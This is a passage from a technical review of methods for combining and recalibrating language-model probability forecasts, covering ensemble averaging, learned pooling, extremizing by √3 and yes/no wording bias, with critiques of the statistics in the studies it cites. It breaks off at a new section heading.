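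*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Its system's Brier score fell sharply as the number of averaged forecasts rose from one to five, and modestly from five to fifteen. But the formula predicts a curve of this shape for any correlation below 1. Averaging five runs always gives 80% of the gain available from an unlimited number, and averaging fifteen gives 93%, whether the total gain is 0.02 or 0.002. The flattening can therefore help decide how many runs to use, but it doesn't show how much averaging improves the score. Runs may also have differed more in this system than in the GPT-5.4 system, for instance if their searches found different articles.

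A developer can estimate the possible gain from averaging before any outcomes are known by running the system twice on about a hundred questions. Half the average squared difference between the two forecasts estimates the variance between runs, which is the most that averaging can gain. If the runs typically differ by 6 percentage points, this maximum is about 0.0018. Training a model on outcomes may also reduce this variance, without extra runs.

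### Several estimates in one answer

Averaging several estimates from one person can improve accuracy too. Psychologists call this "the crowd within", after a 2008 paper by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler. People in such studies may give their estimates at separate times, which lets them think about the question afresh. A language model, however, can write five estimates in a single answer.

Averaging several estimates from one model may add little, as an example in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) shows. GPT-6.1 Sol read a description of a keen birdwatcher and estimated the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave numbers spread around that answer (0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%), and their weighted average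 was 1.9%.

Jhang compared four prompts in a preregistered test on four other models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, using two kinds of problem. One kind requires Bayes' rule. For example, if 10% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the condition. The other kind gives either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and asks for the overall chance of success, which is the same either way. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

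| Prompt | Bayes' rule | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

On the Bayes' rule problems, the weighted average of several estimates had twice the error of a single estimate. Asking for weights accounts for 2.75 points of this increase, because the models wrote worse estimates when they also had to supply weights. The weighting arithmetic had little effect, since the error changed by only 0.05 points when Jhang averaged the same estimates without the weights.

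The improvement on the framing problems came from Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points with weighted estimates. Judging by the average for all four models, the other three already made almost no framing errors. Across those three, weighted estimates raised the average framing error by 2.8 points.

The effect also varied between models in an earlier preregistered part of the study, where Jhang told them that something had happened and then asked for its probability, which should be close to 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates raised gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points.

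These results are weak evidence about the effect on real forecasts. The main test used only 12 Bayes' rule scenarios and 8 framing pairs. A model could calculate the answers to all of them, and doing so was by far the best remedy. No formula gives the probability that a government will fall, and errors on such questions come largely from missing or misread evidence. Still, the results are reason enough to test this kind of prompt before using it, since it can make a model's estimates worse.

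### Different models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for combining forecasts from different models. They queried twelve models from 2023 three times each on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy between the models' median forecast and that of a crowd drawn from 925 human forecasters. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

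Different models tend to make similar errors, so averaging them helps less than averaging the same number of independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro puts it at 1.3). Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. All three models also overestimated the probability of events by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of about 11 points.

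The correlation of 0.77 does not show that the models reason alike, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and their answers scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both errors include the result of the same toss. A high correlation does mean that averaging can't lower the Brier score much, but some of the remaining error comes from chance that nobody could have predicted. For the same reason, comparing the models' correlation with people's is fair only if both groups answer similar questions and the researcher measures error the same way for both.

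When accurate models make highly correlated errors, adding a less accurate model with different errors may improve the average forecast more than adding another accurate one. Suppose one model has a Brier score of 0.16 and another 0.18. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts gives a score of 0.161, slightly worse than using the better model alone. If the correlation is 0.6, the score is 0.136.

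Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for this effect on 113 Metaculus questions. They collected three runs each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to forecast, and tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these models. The best combination used two forecasts from the trained model, one each from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok, and none from Kimi. Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest to replace. On a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best combination without Grok scored 1.7 points lower. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

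The search allowed at most three runs per model, so it had to mix models to choose five forecasts, and the fact that it did so is not evidence that diversity helps. A separate test of different weights provides better evidence. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7.

The ranking of contributions is fragile, although Aitchison and colleagues regard it as robust and the sizes as only indicative. Grok's contribution of 1.7 points per question totals 192 points over 113 questions. On this logarithmic scale, raising the probability of what actually happened from 5% to 20% adds 200 points, so a single question could account for Grok's whole advantage. They also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which exaggerates its lead. The case for adding Grok in particular is therefore weak,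 although the general principle has firm mathematical support.

### Learning the weights from past forecasts

A simple average gives every model the same weight. In learned pooling, software instead finds the weights that would have scored best on past questions. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used it to test whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They arranged 70 models from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. Within each group, they took every pair of models that were both weaker than the best one, which made 1,121 pairs in all. The pooled forecast was

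p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂,

with weights fitted on half the data and tested on the other half. It equaled or beat the group's best model for 28.1% of pairs, compared with 6.2% for the simple average. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair succeeded. Larger pools added little, with successes in 12 groups for three models and 11 for four or five.

Some of this gain is recalibration, because the weights, which can't be negative, don't have to add up to 1. In one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a weight of 0.53 and GPT-4o one of 0.13, so if both models forecast 90%, the pooled forecast is about 60%. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so pooling lowers every forecast as well as combining them. For pairs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the weights add up to about 1, so the pool is close to a true average.

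Peng and colleagues checked this explanation by applying Platt scaling to each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model equaled or beat the group's best original model in 7 of 16 groups, but equaled or beat the best pair in only 2. Recalibration therefore explains much of the pairs' success against the original models, though pooling seems to add something. How much it adds is uncertain, because Peng and colleagues selected the winners on the test data, and each group had about 70 pairs but only about 12 single models, which gave the pairs more chances to win by luck. A fairer comparison would recalibrate both the pair's average and the strongest model, and choose the pair before seeing the test results.

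A pool with negative weights can cancel errors that its models share, which an average can't do. If a rumor skews two models' forecasts, but only one model also has useful evidence, subtracting part of the other's forecast from that model's removes some of the rumor's effect. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found negative weights when combining 15 models without web search. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and tested them on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

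| Method | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 | not compared here |
| Simple average | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |

Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability, gave nine of the 15 models negative weights. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while a model's accuracy had almost no effect on the size of its weight. Douven concludes that learned pooling works by using differences between the models' errors rather than by picking the best models.

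The scores suggest that most of the gain came from correcting the simple average's overconfidence. The simple average scored worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, because its forecasts were often far from 50% but its AUC was no better than chance. Logistic regression improved on the simple average by 0.072, but ignoring the models altogether would have achieved 0.063 of that. The rise in AUC suggests that the learned pools also found some real information, but 94 questions are too few to measure it well.

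The weights may also work less well on new questions. Some models could have learned the answers to the older questions in training, so the fitting may have given them extra weight for recall that was useless on the newer ones. Douven treats this as a handicap that learned pooling overcame. But with 15 overlapping forecasters and 160 questions, many different sets of weights would fit almost equally well. A developer with a short record is safer starting from equal weights and allowing only small departures. If the average of well-chosen models is still too close to 50%, extremizing may help, but that is a separate correction.

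### Whether models share human errors

Models from different companies may make similar errors because they learned from much of the same human writing. If so, they may also share errors with people, and adding human forecasts to an average of model forecasts would cancel less error than expected.

Spiro tested this by comparing average bias across five subjects. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the models' biases correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters on Metaculus. Both overestimated the likelihood of technology events most, by about 25 points. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

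Five subjects are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation just misses statistical significance (p = 0.053) and depends heavily on technology, which had only 16 questions from before the launch. Without technology, it falls to about 0.55. For questions resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but from only 60 questions. The coin-toss problem also applies here. If, by chance, unusually few technology events occurred, people and models would both appear to have overestimated them, even if they shared no bias.

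On the same 568 questions, the human crowd was more accurate than the best model, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161, so people avoided many of the models' errors. In Schoenegger and colleagues' earlier study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the human median, but averaging the human and model forecasts worked better than using the models' revised forecasts.

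## Extremizing: moving an average forecast away from 50%

Averaging forecasts reduces scatter but can leave the result too close to 50%, which extremizing is meant to correct. Extremizing has often improved the forecasts of groups of people, and in November 2025 *AIA Forecaster* reported a clear gain from it for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues applied the same adjustment to another model's forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), it made them worse. The conflicting results don't come from rival laboratories, since Alur worked on both studies.

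### Why averages of human forecasts are too cautious

Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in 2014: the probability scale is compressed, and each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Peker and Wilkening restate both in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (2022).

Compression means that people overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate the probability of near-certain ones. Averaging doesn't remove this shared error, and the limits of 0% and 100% make it worse. Suppose the right answer is 95% and everyone errs by 10 points, half too high and half too low. The low half say 85%, but the high half can't go above 100%, so the average is 92.5%.

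The median avoids this last problem, because it depends only on how many people err in each direction. *AIA Forecaster* compares the mean and median on 498 ForecastBench questions. The general public's mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.159, and its median had 0.145. For superforecasters the scores were 0.112 and 0.111, and for ten runs of OpenAI's o3 they were both 0.114. Careless answers could also explain the public's gap, but whatever makes the public's mean less accurate than its median barely affects repeated runs of one model. The runs' forecasts could still all be too close to 50% by the same amount, which would affect the mean and median alike.

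When forecasters each have different evidence, their average is too cautious even if none of them makes an error. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before any evidence comes in, and two forecasters each put it at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence is independent, someone who had all of it would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. If both forecasters relied on the same article, 70% is still the right answer because there is only one piece of evidence.

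Independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, so two independent forecasts of 70% (log-odds of 0.85) combine to 1.69, or 84%. Their average is still 0.85, so it must be multiplied by 2. In general, the average of n forecasts must be multiplied by n if their evidence is independent and by 1 if it is identical. If two forecasters share half their evidence, the shared half counts once and each forecaster's own half is added to it. The total is then 1.5 times the average, which is 1.27, or 78%. You can't tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

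Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, found evidence that partial information matters in practice. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast political events for a US intelligence research agency. Treating the differences between people as random error leads to combining their forecasts with some kind of average. Satopää and colleagues instead assumed that people differ because they use different information, and estimated from the forecasts how much each person knew and how much of that information they shared with others. Their combined forecasts were noticeably more accurate than the averages.

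### Copies of one model have little separate evidence

Five runs of a model on the same news articles have nearly identical evidence. If all five give 70%, their agreement adds almost no information, and the combined forecast should stay near 70%. Treating the five forecasts as if they were based on independent evidence would raise it to 98.6%.

Runs that do their own searches can find different evidence. Murphy shows five runs of a forecasting system on one Metaculus question. All started at 50%, but they found different articles, and their forecasts spread to a standard deviation of 20 points. That is unusually wide for the system, whose forecasts on market questions had an average standard deviation of 3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That average had been 9 points before the system began keeping a written summary of its evidence.

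Satopää and colleagues point out that people who read the same article may use different parts of it. The same could be true of runs of a model, with one run giving more weight to a poll and the next to the state of the economy. But differences between runs can also be noise, which is a reason to average the runs but not to extremize the average. A developer needs question outcomes to tell whether the differences reflect separate evidence or noise. Models from different companies may bring somewhat more separate evidence, though the high correlations between their errors suggest an extremizing factor well below the number of models.

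Partial evidence is therefore a weak reason to extremize the average of several runs. Compression could be a better reason, because a model's forecasts may be too close to 50% in every run. In that case, the right extremizing factor depends on how compressed the forecasts are, and a developer may need to extremize even a single forecast.

### The formula and the factor √3

Extremizing multiplies the average log-odds by a factor d:

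logit(p′) = d · [logit(p₁) + … + logit(pₙ)] / n

Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root. Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The product of these odds is 14, and its cube root is 2.41, which is a probability of 71%. Raising 2.41 to the power √3 gives odds of 4.59, or 82%.

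So extremizing is Platt scaling applied to the geometric mean of the odds, with slope d and no intercept. *AIA Forecaster* presents this identity as new, but Peker and Wilkening had already written extremizing as a slope and an intercept on log-odds. In practice, someone who extremizes by a fixed factor assumes in advance that the forecasts are too cautious, instead of fitting the slope to outcomes as in Platt scaling.

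The AIA system uses a fixed factor of √3, about 1.73, which comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* They consider someone who wants to estimate a quantity such as next year's economic growth. This person knows the historical average, 3%, and has three forecasts, of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, but doesn't know how far the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden look for a factor that performs as well as possible in the worst case. They assume, roughly, that each further piece of evidence is worth less the more one already knows. For k experts, their factor is

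d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

This gives a factor of 1.29 for two experts, 1.42 for three and 1.60 for eight, approaching √3 as the number of experts grows. In the growth example, the forecasts average 1.33%, which is 1.67 points below the historical figure. Multiplying that distance by 1.42 moves the estimate to 0.64%.

The factor is a compromise between forecasts based on identical evidence, which need no extremizing, and forecasts based on independent evidence, which need a lot. Its guaranteed benefit is modest. With five experts, a plain average achieves at least 34% of the improvement that pooling all their evidence would bring, and the extremized average achieves at least 41%.

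The theorem gives little support for how AI forecasters use √3. Its formula moves an average away from a known starting point, not from 50%. It also stretches the quantity itself rather than the log-odds, so with a starting point of 50%, an average probability of 90% would become 119%. The value √3 applies only to a large number of experts. For a single forecast, the formula gives a factor of 1, which means no extremizing. For a language model, √3 is therefore a convenient guess that needs to be tested against outcomes.

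Extremizing lowers the expected Brier score only if the new forecast is closer to the true probability than the old one. If the true probability is halfway between the two forecasts, the expected score stays the same.

| Original forecast | After √3 | Helps if the true probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97% |

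A test with few events can easily make extremizing look better than it is. Suppose events forecast at 90% happen 90% of the time. Raising those forecasts to 98% improves the score by about 0.01 when the event happens and worsens it by about 0.15 when it doesn't, so the average score gets worse. But in a test with ten such events, there is a 35% chance that all ten happen, in which case extremizing improves the score.

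### When forecasters share a biased starting point

Multiplying log-odds by a number greater than 1 moves every forecast away from 50%, which makes sense if the forecasters started from 50%. Suppose they both start at 70%, and each sees independent evidence against the event that lowers their forecast to 60%. Their combined evidence should lower the probability to 49%, but doubling the log-odds of their average forecast raises it from 60% to 69%, so the correction moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

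Peker and Wilkening found that a crowd's average forecast is often on the wrong side of 50%. They collected 910 tasks from earlier experiments, mostly true-or-false statements about science, with others about state capitals, American football and the prices of artworks. The average was above 50% for 416 of the 437 true statements, but it was also above 50% for 263 of the 473 false ones, and extremizing moves all 263 of those averages in the wrong direction.

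Their remedy is to estimate the starting point and extremize away from that. Each person also predicts the average of everyone else's forecasts. Someone with no private evidence should expect the others to agree with them on average, so the starting point is the forecast at which a person's two answers match. Suppose people who say 90% expect others to average 75%, and people who say 50% expect others to average 59%. A straight line through these answers puts the starting point at 65%.

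With this method, the average fell on the correct side of the estimated starting point in 703 tasks, compared with 626 when the dividing line was 50%. The improvement came entirely from false statements, where the number of correct directions rose from 210 to 433, while errors on true statements rose from 21 to 167. The tasks were also trivia questions, on which a common misconception can mislead nearly everyone, so shared bias may be less common in forecasts of future events.

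Language models may well share a bias, because they learn from similar text and tend to overestimate the probability of the event they are asked about. If the right answer is 45% and this tendency adds ten points, extremizing by √3 raises the resulting 55% to 59%.

Many forecasting questions also have a natural starting point far from 50%. Murphy calculated base rates for the data-series questions in ForecastBench, and for whether a count of armed-conflict events will rise at all, the rate is 23%. If two independent pieces of evidence each raise that to 35%, the two together justify 49%. Extremizing 35% away from 50% by √3 lowers it to 25%, almost back to the base rate. Where the base rate is known, extremizing away from it avoids this error:

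logit(p′) = m + d · (average log-odds − m)

Here m is the log-odds of the base rate. Murphy tested a similar formula with factors of 1 or less, which pull a forecast toward its starting point when the runs disagree. Tuning on ForecastBench gave a factor of 1, so pulling forecasts toward the starting point didn't help. The test didn't allow factors above 1, so it can't show whether pushing forecasts away from the starting point would have helped.

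### The AIA Forecaster's gain

According to *AIA Forecaster*, language models hedge toward 50%, often giving 60% to events that should get 85% and 95% to events that are certain. The paper suggests that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. It doesn't test this explanation, which would require comparing forecasts from the same model before and after post-training. Other research attributes models' overconfidence in their own answers to post-training, so the cause of the hedging remains uncertain.

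One excerpt from o3's reasoning illustrates the hedging. Asked whether a swimming record would stand for another month, o3 calculated a 0.13% chance per week that it would fall, or about 0.6% for the month. It then lowered its answer from 98% to 97%, explicitly as a hedge. The Paris Olympics took place that month, which justified some caution, but 97% still allows five times the risk that o3 had calculated. A second excerpt is less convincing. o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would gain over the next month, after considering headlines, thin summer trading and the index's record of rising in about 61% of past months. The index rose, but a forecast so close to the historical rate isn't evidence of hedging. Changing the prompt largely failed to reduce o3's hedging.

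The system uses o3 to search and forecast ten times per question. A supervisor, which is another call to the model, then looks for disagreements among the forecasts and searches for evidence to settle them. It replaces the average forecast only when it is highly confident in its revision. The last step is Platt scaling with a slope of √3. The table gives Brier scores for several corrections on the 498 ForecastBench questions. The uncorrected average scored 0.1140.

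| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized log-odds average | 0.1085 | not tested | not tested |
| Isotonic regression | not tested | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Least-squares line | not tested | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the curves fitted on ForecastBench, the software corrected each forecast with a curve fitted to all the others. The other dataset consists of the questions that Halawi and colleagues released. Platt scaling fitted on those questions improved forecasts only about half as much as Platt scaling fitted on ForecastBench, and less than the fixed factor did. Isotonic regression lost most of its gain when fitted on those questions, as one would expect of a flexible curve.

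The √3 correction may not account for all of the improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The plain average of ten runs scores 0.1140, but 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor. The supervisor alone lowers the score to 0.1125, so if the corrected score includes the supervisor, the √3 correction contributed only 0.0049 of the 0.0064 improvement. The extremized log-odds average improved the score by 0.0055, and it can't include the supervisor because it combines the ten forecasts directly. About 0.005 therefore seems a fair estimate of the gain from extremizing on these questions.

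The correction moved the system from slightly behind superforecasters, who scored 0.1110 on the same questions, to slightly ahead of them, though the final difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). Extremizing helps superforecasters too. Their best slope was 1.72, almost exactly √3, but at that slope they still scored slightly worse than the system did with √3. The superforecasters' forecast for each question is the median of about eight people, who had some separate evidence, so partial evidence would lead us to expect a slope well above 1.

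The system's own best slope was higher, at 2.27, even though the system combines runs of a single model. This looks like hedging, but the estimate is imprecise. Using the fitted slope instead of √3 (about 1.73) improved the score by only 0.0005, so the data are only weak evidence for 2.27 over 1.73.

The slope may also be higher because ForecastBench includes some questions with almost certain answers. By Murphy's calculations, swimming records survive 99% of the time, and a tenfold jump in conflict events practically never happens. A forecaster who gives 95% or 5% on such questions gains from any amount of extremizing. On share prices, however, every system Murphy compared did no better than chance, so extremizing a forecast of 60% only adds error. A single slope for the whole benchmark averages over both kinds of question. Lu found o3 overconfident about likely events on Metaculus, so even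 with the same model, a developer can't assume the forecasts will be too cautious.

### The same factor on GPT-5.1

Yuan and colleagues mainly studied contradictions between forecasts. For example, a model may give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, even though every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. They collected forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related ones, such as its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of narrower and broader versions. GPT-5.1 then forecast these too.

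A forecast for an event and one for its negation should add up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 points. Forecasts for the negated questions also had a worse Brier score (0.176, compared with 0.152 for the original questions), although a consistent forecaster would score the same on both.

Yuan and colleagues' main proposal is a trained reconciler, a smaller open model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) that reads GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of related questions and revises each forecast. Its training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecast. They compared it with several simpler methods, including extremizing by √3.

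| Method | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.1517 | |
| GPT-5.1 asked to make its forecasts consistent | 0.1577 | 4.0% worse |
| Platt scaling with √3 | 0.1542 | 1.7% worse |
| Shrinkage toward the group's average | 0.1503 | 0.9% better |
| Smallest change that removes contradictions | 0.1474 | 2.8% better |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | 6.6% better |
| Trained reconciler | 0.1375 | 9.3% better |

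Shrinkage is nearly the reverse of extremizing. It pulls each forecast toward the average for its group of related questions, and pulls harder when repeated runs vary more. Shrinkage improved the score slightly, but the same method applied to log-odds made it 2.3% worse, so the small gain doesn't prove that the forecasts were too extreme.

Projecting the forecasts onto the set of consistent probabilities removes contradictions with the smallest possible change. It turns the candidate's 40% and 50% into 45% for both. But because it ignores the reasons behind each forecast, it may make a good forecast worse by moving it toward a bad one.

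Most of the reconciler's gain in accuracy comes from GPT-5.1's written reasoning. Without it, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The related questions contributed much less. A version given ten runs of the same question instead improved the score by 8.9%, and a version trained without any penalty for contradictions improved it by 9.7%. Neither differed significantly from the full method. The reconciler's lead over a plain average of ten runs wasn't significant either (p = 0.21), so its clearest advantage is consistency. It reduced the squared error for negated pairs by 89%, compared with 76% for averaging.

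Extremizing increased that error by 61% because it can push the total for an event and its negation further from 100%. If a model gives 60% to each, the total is 120%. Extremizing with √3 raises both to 67% and the total to 134%.

### Why the same factor helped once and hurt once

GPT-5.1 may have hedged less than o3. Its worse score after extremizing doesn't show that it was overconfident. If events it gives 70% happen 75% of the time, the model is hedging, and a slope of 1.3 would correct the forecast. A slope of √3 would move it to 81%, which is slightly further from 75% than the original forecast was. The prompts also differed. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalize overconfidence, which if anything should have encouraged hedging and given extremizing more to correct.

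The two studies also applied √3 to different things. The AIA system corrects a forecast based on ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues seem to correct single runs. They describe their input as an ensemble mean in one place, but their formulas suggest single runs, and their uncorrected score of 0.1517 is that of one run, whereas the ten-run average scored 0.1417. That improvement of 0.01 from averaging implies that single runs were noisy, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points on the same question.

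Extremizing a single run magnifies its noise along with its evidence. Suppose three runs give 55%, 70% and 82%, and the true probability is 81%. Extremizing their average by a factor of √3 removes nearly all of its avoidable loss of 0.012, but extremizing each run separately lowers their average avoidable loss only from 0.027 to 0.022. If the true probability is instead 76%, extremizing makes almost no difference to the loss of the average, but raises the average loss of the single runs from 0.017 to 0.021. A factor of √3 could therefore make single runs worse without harming their average, even when the amount of hedging is the same.

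The mix of questions is another possible explanation. In the AIA test, 76 of the 498 questions (15%) came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and every question had equal weight. Yuan and colleagues used 243 such questions and 1,344 from data series, but weighted the two groups equally, so the market and platform questions made up half of the score. If extremizing helps mostly on data questions with nearly certain answers, this weighting alone would make it look worse in their test. Neither paper reports the effect of extremizing by √3 separately for the two groups.

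The supervisor is a less likely cause. It contributed at most 0.0015 to the AIA result, and GPT-5.1's forecasts didn't use one. It also may not help in general. On 1,610 harder market questions, the complete AIA system scored slightly worse (0.1258) than o3 without the supervisor (0.1242). Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests on ForecastBench and found it worse than a simple average.

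Chance may also have played a part, because neither paper reports a significance test of √3 against no correction. The two studies differed in model, questions, weighting and number of runs, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Applying √3 to GPT-5.1's ten-run average, and scoring market and data questions separately, would answer much of this without new forecasts. For now, a developer who combines runs of one model has better reason to start from a factor of 1 than from √3. Any slope should be fitted to averaged forecasts on resolved questions, and the fit should allow values below 1.

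## Bias toward yes or no and sensitivity to wording

If a model adds ten percentage points to the probability of whatever the question asks about, averaging several runs leaves its forecasts ten points too high. Extremizing can't correct this either. Fitting an intercept can, but that requires resolved questions. Survey researchers have a remedy for a similar bias in people that doesn't require known outcomes.

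Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Braun explains in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) that "Is the weather good?" can get a different answer than "Is the weather good or bad?", and that one estimate of the effect in people is about 10%. The standard remedy is to write half the items in reverse. For example, a questionnaire on sociability might include both "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties". Someone who agrees with everything would look sociable on one item and unsociable on the other, so the bias cancels out.

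To do the same with a forecast, a developer asks for the probability that an event will happen, p, and in a separate session for the probability that it won't, r. The corrected forecast is

(p + 1 − r) / 2.

Suppose a model gives 70% to an event and 45% to its reversal. The second answer implies a 55% chance that the event happens, and the average of 70% and 55% is 62.5%. The model's two answers total 115%, which is 15 points too high. If the bias added the same amount to both, it added 7.5 points to each, and the model would have given the event 62.5% without it.

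Treating the bias as a constant addition to the probability can't be quite right near 0% or 100%. Suppose the right answer is 95% and the bias doubles the odds of whatever the question asks about. The model then gives 97.4% to the event and 9.5% to its reversal, which implies 90.5% for the event. Averaging the two probabilities for the event gives 94%, while averaging their log-odds recovers 95% exactly. For the 70% and 45% pair, the two methods give nearly the same result, 62.5% and 62.8%.

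### Evidence in both directions

Early evidence pointed to a yes-bias. In the twelve-model test by Schoenegger and colleagues, 1,007 individual forecasts averaged 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. They suggested that this might be a machine version of acquiescence. They reported a t-statistic of 86.2 for their test of whether the average exceeds 50%, but that figure fits a comparison with 0%, and a comparison with 50% gives about 11. Even 11 overstates the evidence, because the 1,007 forecasts concern only 31 outcomes. If every event had a 57% chance, 14 or fewer would happen about 12% of the time. Schoenegger and colleagues also didn't ask any reversed questions, so the models may have misjudged these particular events rather than favored yes.

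Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, did ask reversed questions and found the opposite bias. They had Google's PaLM 2 forecast 78 events from a prediction market for Google employees, with August 1, 2022 as the forecast date. They also asked about the opposite of each event, such as "Candidate A does not become president" for "Candidate A becomes president". The forecasts averaged 25.3% for the original events and about 60.4% for the reversals. These should total 100% but came to about 86%, so PaLM 2's forecasts were roughly 7 points too low on average for each wording. The bias also depended on the prompt, as forecasts rose when the prompt asked for a rationale before the number.

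Braun looked for acquiescence in five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, using legal texts instead of forecasts. The neutral version of each question offered two options, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" On the seven English tasks, changing the neutral question to a yes-or-no question increased answers equivalent to the second option ("void" in this example) by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that in English the models lean toward the word "no", even when "no" means agreement. The German and Polish tasks showed no clear pattern.

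The published counts don't support the claim about "no" signaling agreement. A model that considers most clauses valid should usually answer "no" when asked if it disagrees that they are valid. Braun compares these "no" answers with how often the model chose "void" in the neutral question, but "void" has the opposite meaning. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose "valid", which is the equivalent answer.

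The reversed-pair test even suggests a yes-bias. Across the English questions, "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" versions should total 100%. They total between 120% and 130% for four of the models and 98% for GPT-4o. The drop from the neutral question may have another cause, since the neutral question always listed the option that later became "yes" first, and models may favor the first option. These results are weak evidence about forecasting because the models classified documents and gave no probabilities.

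Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, provide a broader comparison of recent models. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student who has reviewed for an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. They then asked 16 models for the probability that the student passes and, separately, that the student does not pass. Their measure, in percentage points, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

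They interpret a positive Skew as optimism. Fourteen models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Translating the scenarios changed Skew little. In a related test of 17 models in six languages, the standard deviation of Skew was 7.2 points between models but 1.5 points between languages for the same model.

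Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after post-training. Skew fell in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9. It rose by 53.5 points in a small Gemma model and fell by 2.8 in a Mistral model. Some of these figures are less reliable because, before post-training, two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time and the Mistral model only 11%. But the Qwen and Llama results make it unlikely that post-training shifts skew in the same direction in every model.

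### What OptimismBench's Skew measures

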